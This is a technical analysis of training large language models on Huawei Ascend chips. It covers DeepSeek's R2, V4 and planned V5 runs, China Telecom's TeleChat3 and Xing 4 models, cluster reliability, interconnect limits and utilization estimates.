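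Wrong numbers are worse still, because the job can continue while the model deteriorates. In a training run on 32,000 GPUs, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) counted 37 interruptions from numerical problems and traced them to only seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. The run still achieved 95% to 97% effective training time, but its engineers had mature software and could focus on finding the bad server. On an unfamiliar platform, engineers also have to consider whether an operator, the compiler or their own port of the model is wrong. The *Foundation Model Training Accuracy Debugging Guide* for MindStudio, Huawei's development tools, lists symptoms of such problems, including loss curves that don't match the expected ones, sudden spikes, and values that are no longer valid numbers.

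A team could spend months on a problem of this kind without getting a usable model. This is one plausible account of what happened to R2, but no source describes the failure in enough detail to confirm it.

### Slow and unreliable links

A slow network lengthens every step but doesn't stop the run. If chips spend 30% of a step waiting for data and the links become half as fast, the step takes 30% longer. The usual remedy is to overlap communication with computation, as both DeepSeek and Huawei did for their MoE models.

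*Accelerating Model Training on Ascend Chips*, which Huawei engineers co-wrote with university researchers, shows that overlapping communication with computation on Ascend often cut computing performance by 20% to 40%, because the two compete for access to the chip's memory. Overlap can still save time overall, but less than a simple calculation would predict.

The paper also measured how much a slow network can delay training. In a test of the 100-billion-parameter PanGu-α on 128 chips, communication that didn't overlap with computation took up about 48% of each step, even after two rounds of tuning. Much of the traffic consisted of small messages, which use the links inefficiently, and combining them raised throughput by 5%. The paper's servers use the original Ascend 910 and have network links of 100 gigabits per second, half as fast as those in the Pangu Ultra cluster, so a newer cluster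 should do better.

Links that fail intermittently are a bigger threat. The engineers found that most network trouble came from broken links and "port flapping", in which a connection repeatedly drops and comes back. On a cluster of 18,000 Ascend chips, training speed fluctuated between 10 and 106 TFLOP/s per chip and averaged 85, or 84% of what they expected. They repaired four links between network switches, removed 30 servers with flapping ports, memory failures and other faults, and moved log files from remote to local storage. Speed then stayed between 63 and 108 TFLOP/s and averaged 101.

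If each server held eight chips, the 30 servers contained 240 of the 18,000 chips, or 1.3%. A few faulty parts and a badly placed log file had reduced the whole cluster's speed by a sixth. This is the best-documented evidence for the complaint about stability, and it comes partly from Huawei's own staff. It also shows that engineers who know the system can largely fix the problem.

The network would have been particularly difficult for DeepSeek because its engineers had designed V3's expert traffic around the H800's links, and that work would not have carried over to Ascend. They would have needed new communication code and possibly a different way of distributing the experts.

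### Immature software

Software can stop a run if a necessary operation is missing or gives wrong results. More often it makes the run slow. *Accelerating Model Training on Ascend Chips* sorts 135 tuning cases by their main cause:

| Main cause of slow training | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| CPU work, such as compiling operations and sending them to the chip | 37.0% |
| Inefficient computation on the chip | 31.9% |
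| Communication | 17.0% |
| Reading and preparing data | 8.9% |
| Too little overlap between different kinds of work | 5.2% |

Communication was the main problem in only one case in six, which suggests that the complaint about software deserves at least as much attention as the one about links. The cases include small image and recommendation models, so the shares could differ for large language models.

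The paper describes a customer moving MobileNetV1-SSD, a small model for detecting objects in images, from an Nvidia A800 to Ascend. The model first ran on Ascend at 43% of its A800 speed. The inputs to some operations changed shape, so the system kept recompiling those operations. The code also repeatedly made the CPU and the Ascend chip wait for each other. After the engineers fixed these problems and a faulty assignment of CPU cores, the model reached 90% of its A800 speed. A mixture-of-experts language model is also at risk of repeated recompilation, because the number of tokens each expert receives changes at every step.

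Ascend chips can also slow down in a way Nvidia users wouldn't expect. If the main computing cores don't support an operation's number format, a much slower auxiliary processor runs the operation instead. The program still works, but it can run much more slowly until somebody finds the operation and converts its inputs to a supported format.

Even Huawei's recommended settings could be far from optimal. In the PanGu-α test, training would have taken 2,856 hours with an official MindSpore configuration. Replacing and combining inefficient operations cut this to 1,392 hours, and better parallelism and communication reduced it to 936 hours.

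Some of these problems aren't specific to Ascend. On a run with about 9,000 chips, speed repeatedly fell from around 60 TFLOP/s per chip to as little as 14 because Python was clearing unused memory on different chips at different times. The same can happen on Nvidia hardware, but far more people train models on it, so someone has probably already solved a given problem.

The software has since improved, at least for standard methods. Swift's *NPU Support*, a 2026 guide for a library that trains and fine-tunes language models, lists continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning as supported on Ascend. This support is less useful to a company like DeepSeek, which writes much of its low-level code itself.

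### Huawei's reliability claims

Huawei says it has reduced daily training failures by 70% and raised hardware utilization 1.5-fold. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that neither claim comes with a baseline. A 70% reduction could mean a fall from 10 failures a day to 3, or from 40 to 12. If each failure wastes 35 minutes, the cluster still loses 7% of its time in the first case and 29% in the second.

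CTyun, a customer, gives the clearest recovery times. For the simulated faults in its Ascend test, the limits are one minute to detect a fault, five to locate it and 15 to resume training, a respectable total of 21 minutes. But a crashed process or a dead link is easier to recognise than a chip that is slightly slow or occasionally wrong. The test also doesn't show how often such faults occur in normal use.

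Huawei's recovery software, MindCluster, can isolate faulty chips and recover from network faults. Its April 2026 release notes list improvements to both functions but give no recovery times. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei claims, without a stated baseline, that its new UnifiedBus connections make optical links 100 times as reliable for chips from the 950 generation onwards. This improvement came too late for R2.

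A record like Meta's, with the number of interruptions, their causes and the share of time lost, would settle the question. Huawei published none for its two large Pangu models. Cunningham assumes that a large cluster of domestic chips makes progress during 40% to 75% of the elapsed time, and the width of that range fairly reflects how little developers have disclosed. By comparison, ByteDance achieved 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

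### Does the report contradict the Pangu papers?

Huawei claims it trained its own models on Ascend chips, while the FT's sources said DeepSeek couldn't train R2 on those chips. Both claims can be true, and there are several reasons to expect Huawei to succeed where DeepSeek failed.

The most important difference is probably model design. Huawei chose the shape of its MoE model to suit the 910B, while DeepSeek had developed its methods on Nvidia chips. The 910 chips lack FP8, so DeepSeek would have had to either return to 16-bit arithmetic, losing the extra speed and a training method it had already tested, or develop a new low-precision method for Ascend.

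Huawei also employs the people who write CANN and design the chips. When an operation is slow or wrong, they can read the source code, change the compiler and look at the hardware's internal records. DeepSeek had to work through the visiting engineers. Such help can be effective. Huawei's engineers and their co-authors resolved 223 performance problems for more than 40 clients between 2022 and 2024. But those clients already had working jobs that needed to run faster, and DeepSeek may not have reached that stage.

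DeepSeek also had little time. It released R1 in January and planned to release R2 in May, which left four months to adapt its software, fix whatever went wrong and complete the training. Even a smooth run would have been slow. At the speeds calculated for Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3, 6,144 Ascend 910Bs do about half as much useful work per second as the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. Repeating V3's training would therefore take about twice as long, even with three times as many chips.

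Huawei could accept that because it was training partly to show that its chips work. DeepSeek had a deadline, competitors and Nvidia chips that it already knew how to use, so it had good reason to give up on a run that Huawei would have continued. Huawei may also have had failures. The anonymous essay about the Pangu team describes a failed 230-billion-parameter run and early chips full of bugs. If the essay is accurate, the published papers describe the attempts that worked.

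The FT report does count against the stronger claim that in 2025 a skilled outside company could move a leading model to Ascend within a few months. DeepSeek's engineers were unusually good at low-level optimization and reportedly had Huawei's help on site. A less experienced team might have found the move even harder, but a company that used standard software and a simpler model would have had less Nvidia-specific code to replace. China Telecom reported training its TeleChat3 models on Ascend the same year, so success wasn't limited to Huawei.

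DeepSeek did not give up on Chinese chips. It released V3.1 soon after the FT's story and said the model used a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, as The Decoder reports. In 2026, DeepSeek did some of V4's training on Ascend chips, according to a Reuters report that Cunningham cites.

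## DeepSeek V4 and V5: Ascend post-training, new software and a planned pre-training run

DeepSeek released its V4 models on 24 April 2026, eight months after the Financial Times reported that it had failed to train R2 on Ascend. The company has not disclosed which chips it used to pre-train V4, but they were very likely Nvidia's. Ascend's role in DeepSeek's work has grown since then. In June a Shenzhen team used Ascend chips to further train the finished V4-Pro, and in September DeepSeek released much of its low-level software for Ascend. Unnamed sources now say DeepSeek will pre-train V5 on Ascend in 2027.

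### The chips behind V4

V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six took:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is slightly less than Huawei's dense Pangu Ultra needed, so an Ascend cluster could in principle do this much arithmetic.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives batch sizes and learning rates, but its chapters on infrastructure and pre-training do not specify the chip, cluster size or training time. DeepSeek disclosed more about V3's hardware.

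The technical details point to Nvidia. DeepSeek's engineers describe their kernels for the backward pass in terms of "SMs", the processing units of an Nvidia GPU, and they compared the output of new kernels bit for bit with that of hand-written CUDA versions. In those chapters, Ascend appears only as a second platform on which they tested a way to overlap expert traffic with computation. The speedups they report from that test are for inference, including text generation during reinforcement learning.

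The timing also makes pre-training on Ascend unlikely. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, as Cunningham points out, and the 910C doesn't support that format. The 950 series does, but Huawei was not yet shipping it in volume. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek expected limited throughput for V4 until 950 systems "ship at scale" in the second half of the year. If DeepSeek didn't have enough 950s to serve V4 in April, it is very unlikely to have had enough to pre-train the model months earlier.

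Press reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. In February an unnamed senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, possibly in violation of export controls, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official also predicted that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. Tom's Hardware wrote at the launch that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain "by training on domestic Ascend chips". Huawei said only that DeepSeek had used its chips in some of V4's training, without specifying the stage, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*.

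Reinforcement learning could explain Huawei's claim, since it consists mostly of generating answers, which is inference. If DeepSeek generated those answers on Ascend, Huawei could truthfully say that its chips took part in training. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could handle DeepSeek's current inference demand and much of its post-training. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated that many. No source confirms that DeepSeek divided the work this way.

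### The Shenzhen post-training run

On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a local team had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) lists the participants as the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and Huawei. DeepSeek was not among them. The team further trained the finished model that DeepSeek had published.

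The fullest account is *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Kuaikeji. In one month, the team set up continued training of V4-Pro and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Training ran for more than 1,500 steps without skipping any or producing invalid numbers. By the end, a step took 27 seconds and MFU was 34.9%. Performance tuning had made the most important operators about 14% more efficient.

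The team prepared 3,000 worked examples to make the model better at turning practical problems into mathematical ones. All four of the model's main test scores then improved, one by more than five points. The *SLAI T-Rex* paper on post-training V4 with operations-research documents probably comes from the same project, since SLAI matches the institute's initials.

Kuaikeji gives no token count, but the other figures allow an estimate. If the cluster had 1,000 chips with a peak of 752 TFLOP/s each, then at 34.9% MFU it did 2.6 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second. A 27-second step would cover about 24 million tokens, and 1,500 steps would cover about 36 billion. Both token estimates would be halved if "chip" means one of the 910C's two dies. They would also be lower if the team counted attention computation in its MFU.

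The 3,000 examples can account for only a little of this, since even at 10,000 tokens each they would fill little more than one such step. Either the team used most of the steps for continued training on other text, it repeated the examples many times, or the typical fine-tuning step was much smaller than the MFU figure implies.

### Hard on memory, but short

Updating all the parameters of a model this large is difficult because it takes so much memory. During training, each parameter usually needs about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's records. For V4-Pro that comes to about 26 terabytes, which would fill 200 chips with 128 gigabytes each and leave no room for intermediate results. For inference at one byte per parameter, the parameters fit on 13 chips. Fine-tuning methods that freeze the original parameters and train a small added set avoid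 most of the extra memory use.

The run also put heavy demands on the network. The team combined data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. In each layer, V4-Pro sends a token to six of 384 experts, and DeepSeek no longer limits how many servers those experts can be on. The team also had to optimize V4's new sparse attention, in which a token attends only to selected parts of the earlier text. The engineers had not designed the model, yet they had it training within a month, so Ascend's software must have improved considerably since R2. However, the team included Huawei engineers, who reportedly were at DeepSeek as well.

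As a test of endurance, the run was much weaker.

| | Shenzhen post-training | DeepSeek's pre-training of V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Finished V4-Pro | Random parameters |
| Steps | Just over 1,500 | At least 350,000 |
| Tokens | About 36 billion (estimate) | 33 trillion |
| Computation | About 10²² FLOP (estimate) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

At 27 seconds each, 1,500 steps take 11 hours. Kuaikeji reported several days of continuous training, so many steps must have been slower or the count must omit some. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a job with 1,000 chips would run for about 50 hours between failures. The Shenzhen team could therefore have finished without a hardware fault, even on chips considerably less reliable than Nvidia's. Pre-training V4-Pro on the same cluster at the same speed would take 14 months.

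Pre-training is also harder to keep stable. DeepSeek had repeated loss spikes while training V4, and returning to an earlier state didn't prevent new ones. Its engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers. They capped those values and, after a spike, let the router temporarily choose experts using slightly older parameters. Unlike the Shenzhen team, which started from a pre-trained model, anyone pre-training such a model on Ascend would have to tell this kind of instability apart from chip or software errors.

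### DeepSeek's software for Ascend

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its software components. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, lists them as TileLang, DeepGEMM, DeepEP, FlashMLA, TileKernels and DeepSelect. Huawei opened its low-level instructions to support the work on TileLang, according to *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a Cailianshe news agency report on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网.

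The four main components cover most of the arithmetic and expert traffic in a training step. The table's last column shows what training requires beyond inference.

| Component | Forward pass | Backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TileLang, a language for writing kernels | Turns a short description of operations on blocks of numbers into a fused kernel | Can do the same for the gradient calculations |
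| DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication | Multiplies a layer's inputs by its parameters | Two more multiplications, for the gradients of the inputs and of the parameters |
| DeepEP, for expert traffic | Sends tokens to their experts and returns the results | Sends gradients over the same routes |
| FlashMLA, for attention | Relates each token to earlier ones | Needs separate kernels for attention's gradients |

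TileLang is probably the most important for training, because it makes the other kernels easier to write and change. V4's design would otherwise have required hundreds of small operations, and DeepSeek replaced most of them with fused TileLang kernels. The engineers also moved the CPU's pre-launch checks out of Python, which cut the time they take from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one. If the Ascend version does this too, it would help, because CPU work was the most common cause of slow training in Huawei's 135 tuning cases.

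None of the four is purely training software, and the published descriptions don't specify which Ascend kernels cover the backward pass, so the release could be useful mainly for inference. Training also requires code to add up gradients across copies of the model, run the optimizer, schedule the pipeline and recover from failures. DeepSeek has an internal framework for this, but it isn't among the six components. For V4, the framework has to handle Muon, an optimizer that needs the whole gradient of each matrix at once. This makes Muon incompatible with the usual way of dividing optimizer state among chips.

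Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that in December DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the inference framework it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950DTs.

### The Ascend 950

The 950 comes in two versions built from the same silicon. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei optimized the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt, and the 950DT for training and generating text. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR, so their results apply to the 950DT only where the two chips share a design.

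Their latency test shows how easily a badly sized job can waste the chip's capacity. They ran many copies of a small program in which each memory read depends on the one before. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with 18 copies, 182 with 56 and 391 with 64. The chip has 56 vector cores, so the last eight copies apparently had to wait for a second round. The same can happen in training. The tested chip has 28 matrix cores, so a multiplication split into 29 equal blocks would need two rounds, with 27 cores idle in the second. Kernel writers therefore need to fit the work to the number of cores.

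That number varies among 950 chips. Shan and Patel found many variants with different core counts, memory and cache sizes, although some may exist only for testing. They explain that few dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Because the slowest chip limits training speed, a developer has to obtain thousands of identical chips or divide the work unevenly, and may have to tune its kernels again for each variant.

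The links between chips look much better than in the 910B clusters. *DeepSeek-V4* includes a rule for when expert traffic can hide completely behind computation. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro needs 6 × h × d FLOPs and moves 3 × h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent the token and d is the width of the expert, 3,072. Dividing one by the other gives the limit:

peak FLOP per second ÷ link bytes per second ≤ 2 × d = 6,144

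Tom's Hardware lists 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 2 terabytes per second of link bandwidth for the 950DT, a ratio of 500 FLOPs per byte. For a 910B with the 25-gigabyte-per-second links of the Pangu Ultra cluster, the ratio is about 15,000, so the chips would have to wait for data. The 950DT would be well within the limit even if its bandwidth figure counts both directions, which would raise its ratio to 1,000. But the rule assumes that all the experts can be reached over the fast links, and it doesn't cover the gradients that copies of the model exchange over slower ones.

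Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Industry sources were far less positive in 2025. But good kernels on one chip don't guarantee that thousands of chips will work together for months, and DeepSeek reportedly never managed that with R2.

### The plan for V5

On 3 November 2026 Cailianshe, citing several unnamed people in the supply chain, reported that DeepSeek plans to pre-train V5 on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) credits the story to STAR Market Daily but links to Cailianshe's website, so it is based on the same report.

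The chip and the date come from other sources. 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), a machine-written item on a finance site, cites the outlet Caiwen for the claim that DeepSeek will use the Ascend 950 and aims for 2027. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives the same chip and year.

DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) noted the lack of official confirmation on 4 November, and DeepSeek had made no known announcement by early December.

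The plan fits what Liang reportedly told investors. He called training on domestic chips a major priority and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Huawei's roadmap lists the 950DT for the same quarter. The intention is therefore credible, but chip supply could still delay the run, and DeepSeek could return to Nvidia as it did with R2.

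DeepSeek would be much better prepared this time. The 950 supports FP8, the company has already moved many of its kernels to Ascend, and it has had far longer to prepare than the four months between R1's release and R2's planned release. It may also have some influence over the hardware, since Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips.

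V5's size is unknown, but V4-Pro gives a rough idea of how long pre-training could take. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could complete a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. At the same speed per chip, 16,000 of them could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about two months, with a range of six weeks to six months, which would be slow but practical.

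### What DeepSeek would have to disclose

Huawei can reasonably claim to have shown with Pangu Ultra that a top Chinese model can be pre-trained on domestic chips, although Cailianshe writes that a completed DeepSeek run would settle this for the first time. After R2, it is still unclear whether an outside developer can pre-train a leading model of its own design on Ascend at an acceptable speed and without constant breakdowns. An announcement that DeepSeek "trained V5 on Ascend" would not settle this, because "trained" could again refer to reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

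| Disclosure | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| The share of pre-training tokens processed on Ascend, starting from random parameters | Whether Nvidia chips did part of the run |
| Active parameters, tokens, chip variant, number of chips, and start and end dates | How much of the cluster's capacity became useful training |
| Tokens per second, number format, assumed peak speed and treatment of attention | Whether the MFU figure is comparable with others |
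| Interruptions, rollbacks and time lost, including abandoned runs | Whether the cluster was stable |
| Loss curves for a smaller model trained on both Ascend and Nvidia chips | Whether the arithmetic was sound |

The second row matters most. If DeepSeek used 16,000 950DTs for a run as large as V4-Pro's and finished in two months, each chip would have averaged about 11% of its FP8 peak over calendar time, a respectable result for a first attempt. If the run took six months, the average would be 4%, and few companies with access to Nvidia chips would want to do the same.

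These figures would still come from DeepSeek, but outsiders could check part of the account. DeepSeek designed V4's kernels to be deterministic, so repeating a training step gives exactly the same numbers. If it did the same on Ascend and published two consecutive checkpoints, along with the training code and the text used between them, another team with a few hundred 950DTs could repeat the steps from the first checkpoint to the second. An exact match would be strong evidence that DeepSeek had run those steps on Ascend, because different kinds of chips usually round and add numbers slightly differently.

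## China Telecom: TeleChat3 and Xing 4 on 8,192 Ascend chips

The state-owned operator China Telecom has documented its training on Ascend in more detail than any other Huawei customer. In December 2025 its researchers described TeleChat3, a family of MoE models with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters. They trained the largest on 8,192 Ascend devices. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) covers the Xing 4 series, whose main model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The team pre-trained that model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards with MindSpore.

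Both reports describe the engineering at length, but neither gives the number of training tokens, the MFU, the run dates or the number of failures.

China Telecom is also only partly independent of Huawei. The TeleChat3 report lists 54 authors, 17 of whom work for Huawei, and *TeleChat to Xing4* names Huawei as a collaborator. The two companies have worked together on four generations of models over three years and are now developing MindSpore 3.0 together, according to *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026), an enthusiastic article on the Chinese technology site Zhidx. As a state-owned company, China Telecom also has political reasons to report success with domestic chips. The two projects are therefore good evidence that another organisation can train large models on Ascend with Huawei closely involved, but weaker evidence that a company could do so alone. China Telecom also designed its models around Ascend,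 whereas DeepSeek had to move methods it had developed on Nvidia chips.

### Checking the arithmetic before a run

Different kinds of chips round and add numbers slightly differently, so engineers switching to a new kind have to tell these harmless differences from real errors.

Liu and colleagues first tested each operation separately by running it on an Ascend chip and comparing the result with a "golden baseline", the same operation run on a CPU at higher precision. The CPU calculated in 32 bits for 16-bit inputs and could use 64 bits for 32-bit inputs.

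The permitted error depends on how many additions the operation performs, because each can contribute a rounding error. For 32-bit numbers, the team suggests a tolerance of 0.0001 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.008 for 200,000. For 16-bit numbers, the corresponding tolerances are 0.004 and 0.2.

One operation multiplies a list of numbers together, and its backward pass divides by one of its inputs. When that input was close to zero, the division magnified an acceptable rounding error until the test failed. The team now sets a lower limit on the inputs in such tests. This makes mistakes in the code easier to find, but passing a test is then weak evidence of how the operation behaves if training produces a value below the limit.

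The training program can be wrong even if every operation passes, so Liu and colleagues also compared whole training runs on different hardware. They started with a tiny model on a single device and added devices, parallelism and parameters until a difference appeared. A difference in the first loss value probably comes from the forward pass, while one that appears only after the first backward pass is more likely to come from the gradients or the optimizer.

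One example comes from an MoE project on thousands of devices. Before the main run began, the loss curves on two hardware platforms diverged substantially. The engineers loaded identical parameters and data on both platforms, and the first loss values matched, but the backward pass gave different results. They saved and compared the intermediate values and found that the software applied weight decay inconsistently. Weight decay is a small reduction that the optimizer makes to parameters at each update to keep them from growing too large. After the engineers fixed the inconsistency, the curves agreed.

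So the cause was software, and the chip's arithmetic was fine. Comparing against a second platform was useful because the faulty version might have trained without crashing, and its loss curve might have looked normal on its own. Liu and colleagues don't name the other platform, but it was probably Nvidia's. A developer with no access to Nvidia chips would have to find such errors some other way.

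Changing how the job is split across chips can also introduce errors. For example, the software might not add up the gradients from every copy of the model, or might not divide a loss by the number of chips that share a layer. The team tests these changes on a separate cluster and compares results before and after each one.

### What made TeleChat3 faster

The TeleChat3 report gives the effect of most of its optimizations separately.

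| Change | Measured effect |
| --- | --- |
| Interleaved pipeline, with communication during computation | About 10% faster training |
| Sending tokens between servers first, then to experts within each server | About 15% higher throughput with experts spread over 16 devices |
| Overlapping expert traffic with computation | Expert traffic falls from 30% to 5% of communication time |
| Fusing a matrix multiplication with the operations that follow it | One operation runs about 85% faster |
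| Reserving CPU cores for training | 1–2% higher throughput on small clusters, 10–15% on large ones |
| Changing the chip's power-saving rule | 25–30% higher throughput on 4,096 devices |
| Changing how the host computer manages memory access | 3–5% higher throughput on 4,096 devices |

Multiplying these gains together would be wrong, because the team measured them on different clusters and against different baselines. The 85% gain from fusion applies to a single operation, and the report doesn't give its effect on a full training step.

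The largest gain for a whole job came from a change to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The firmware treats consistently very short operations as a sign of a light workload and lowers the Ascend chip's clock speed to save power. MoE models need many short operations to send tokens to experts and collect the results, so the chips slowed down in the middle of training. The team changed the firmware's threshold to prevent this.

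An outside company's engineers would have seen slow chips and might have spent weeks improving their own code. Even after finding the cause, they would probably have needed Huawei to change the firmware.

Memory access caused a similar problem. Monitoring software queries the chips at regular intervals to check their health, and under the host's strict memory settings these queries slowed training. Switching to a more direct memory-access mode removed most of the fluctuation in training speed.

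The team also automated the choice of parallelism. Its tool estimates the memory and time each arrangement needs, then uses integer linear programming to assign layers to pipeline stages. For the 438-billion-parameter model on 4,096 devices, the tool's arrangement took 39.97 seconds per step, compared with 40.08 for the experts' best hand-designed one. The speeds are practically the same, but the tuning took half a day instead of a week. For a company new to Ascend, that time saving could be worth more than a small gain in throughput.

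Liu and colleagues describe their MFU as "high" without giving a number. The step time allows a rough estimate. Their worked example for the same model and number of devices uses a batch of 16,384 sequences, and the published dimensions imply about 24 billion active parameters. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, each device did:

6 × 24 billion × 16,384 × 4,096 ÷ 39.97 seconds ÷ 4,096 devices ≈ 59 TFLOP/s

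The report cites documentation for the 910B, so the devices were probably 910Bs. On a 910B2, 59 TFLOP/s would be an MFU of 16%, close to what the same calculation gives for Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE. But with sequences of 8,192 tokens, the MFU would be 31%. The report doesn't give the sequence length, so the estimate rules out very high utilization only if the sequences were short.

### Why Xing 4 has fewer, wider layers

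The 910C multiplies matrices fast but is weaker at vector operations and at moving data to and from memory. Every layer needs some of this slower work to normalize values, choose experts and rearrange tokens.

With fewer layers, the chip does less of this extra work. Wider experts keep the model the same size and make each matrix multiplication larger, which uses the matrix units better.

The Xing 4 team compared two designs:

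| | Deeper model | Shallower model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Experts per token, besides one shared expert | 6 | 8 |

The experts hold about the same number of parameters in both models, since 60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048. The shallower model sends each token to more experts but has a quarter fewer attention layers, so its active parameter count is also about the same.

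In large-scale measurements, the shallower model trained about 10% faster, and the team chose it. Huawei had reached a similar conclusion for Pangu Ultra MoE by simulation. *TeleChat to Xing4* doesn't give the speeds or the cluster size behind the 10%. It also states that the shallower design preserves quality but includes no test scores for the two versions, so the faster model may be somewhat worse.

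The report also gives a 4.68-fold increase in throughput, but this is for reading prompts of 256,000 tokens on 32 cards, not for training, and it comes from a Huawei simulator. Compared with ordinary attention, using a small component, the indexer, to select the earlier tokens that matter raised simulated throughput 2.67-fold. Reusing one layer's selection in other layers raised the gain to 4.68-fold. The team warns that the simulator's results may be too optimistic. The released preview does not yet reuse selections, so only the 2.67-fold figure applies to it.

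### Training without pipeline stages

Pipeline stages save memory but leave chips idle. With four stages and eight micro-batches, the idle share is 3 ÷ 11, or 27%.

The Xing 4 team removed the stages and saved memory through hybrid sharding instead:

1. Inside a SuperPoD, each chip permanently stores only a fraction of the parameters in every layer.
2. Shortly before a layer runs, the chips exchange these fractions, so that each has the parameters it needs.
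3. After the calculation, they discard the borrowed parameters and repeat the process for the next layer.
4. In the backward pass, they divide up the gradients in the same way and then add them to those from other SuperPoDs.

All the chips now work on the same layer at the same time, so no chip has to wait for an earlier stage to finish. However, this creates heavy traffic at every layer. If the team had divided the parameters across the whole cluster, much of this traffic would have passed over the slower links between SuperPoDs. Instead, each SuperPoD keeps a complete copy of the parameters, so only gradients have to be sent over those links.

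The software also overlaps much of the communication with computation. While a chip computes the backward pass for one layer, it can collect the next layer's parameters, distribute the previous layer's gradients and exchange gradients with other SuperPoDs. The software sends each parameter matrix directly from where it is stored, whereas PyTorch's standard version copies several matrices into a shared buffer before sending them and copies them out afterwards.

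The team tested the 285-billion-parameter model on 1,024 NPUs with sequences of 262,144 tokens:

| Setup | Seconds per step |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary four-stage pipeline | 36.4 |
| Interleaved pipeline | 34.2 |
| Hybrid sharding | 31.8 |
| Hybrid sharding and a faster optimizer | 28.9 |
| The same, with selective recomputation | 26.9 |
| The same, with earlier gradients for the indexer but no selective recomputation | 24.5 |

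Hybrid sharding raised throughput by 14.5% over the ordinary pipeline, but by only 7.5% over the interleaved one. The interleaved pipeline is the more realistic comparison because Huawei and China Telecom already used interleaving. The new method must also have added some overhead. If the ordinary pipeline was idle 27% of the time, removing only that idle time would have cut the step further, to about 26.5 seconds.

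Chinese press reports put the gain at around 16%. Zhidx gives the step times as 36 and 31 seconds, a gain of 16.1%, so the higher figure probably comes from dropping the decimals in the step times.

The optimizer gain comes from removing repeated work in Muon, which needs the complete gradient matrix for each update. Originally, every chip that held a slice of a matrix assembled the whole matrix and did the same calculation. The team assigned each matrix to one chip, which does the calculation once and sends the slices back to the others.

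With selective recomputation, the software keeps the set of outputs that saves the most recalculation time within the available memory. In one layer, keeping the result of the indexer's training loss saved 38.3 milliseconds and used 193 megabytes. Keeping the result of one large matrix multiplication saved 15.9 milliseconds and used 656 megabytes, so keeping the loss result saved about eight times as much time per megabyte.

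The last row's gain comes from computing the indexer's gradients immediately after each layer, which frees memory sooner. The team tested the last two improvements separately and did not report a time with both applied.

At 24.5 seconds per step, the cluster processed about 171,000 tokens per second. Counting only the active parameters, each NPU did about 17 useful TFLOP/s, less than 5% of the rated speed of one of the 910C's dies. But this test used extremely long sequences. The indexer and its training loss took up 52% of the computing time in a layer's forward pass, and the TFLOP/s figure excludes the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Training on shorter text should be much faster, so these step times don't show how fast most of the pre-training was.

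### Why CPU cores matter more on a large cluster

If a logging program briefly occupies one of a server's CPU cores, a chip may sit idle waiting for its next operation, and the rest of the cluster then waits for that chip.

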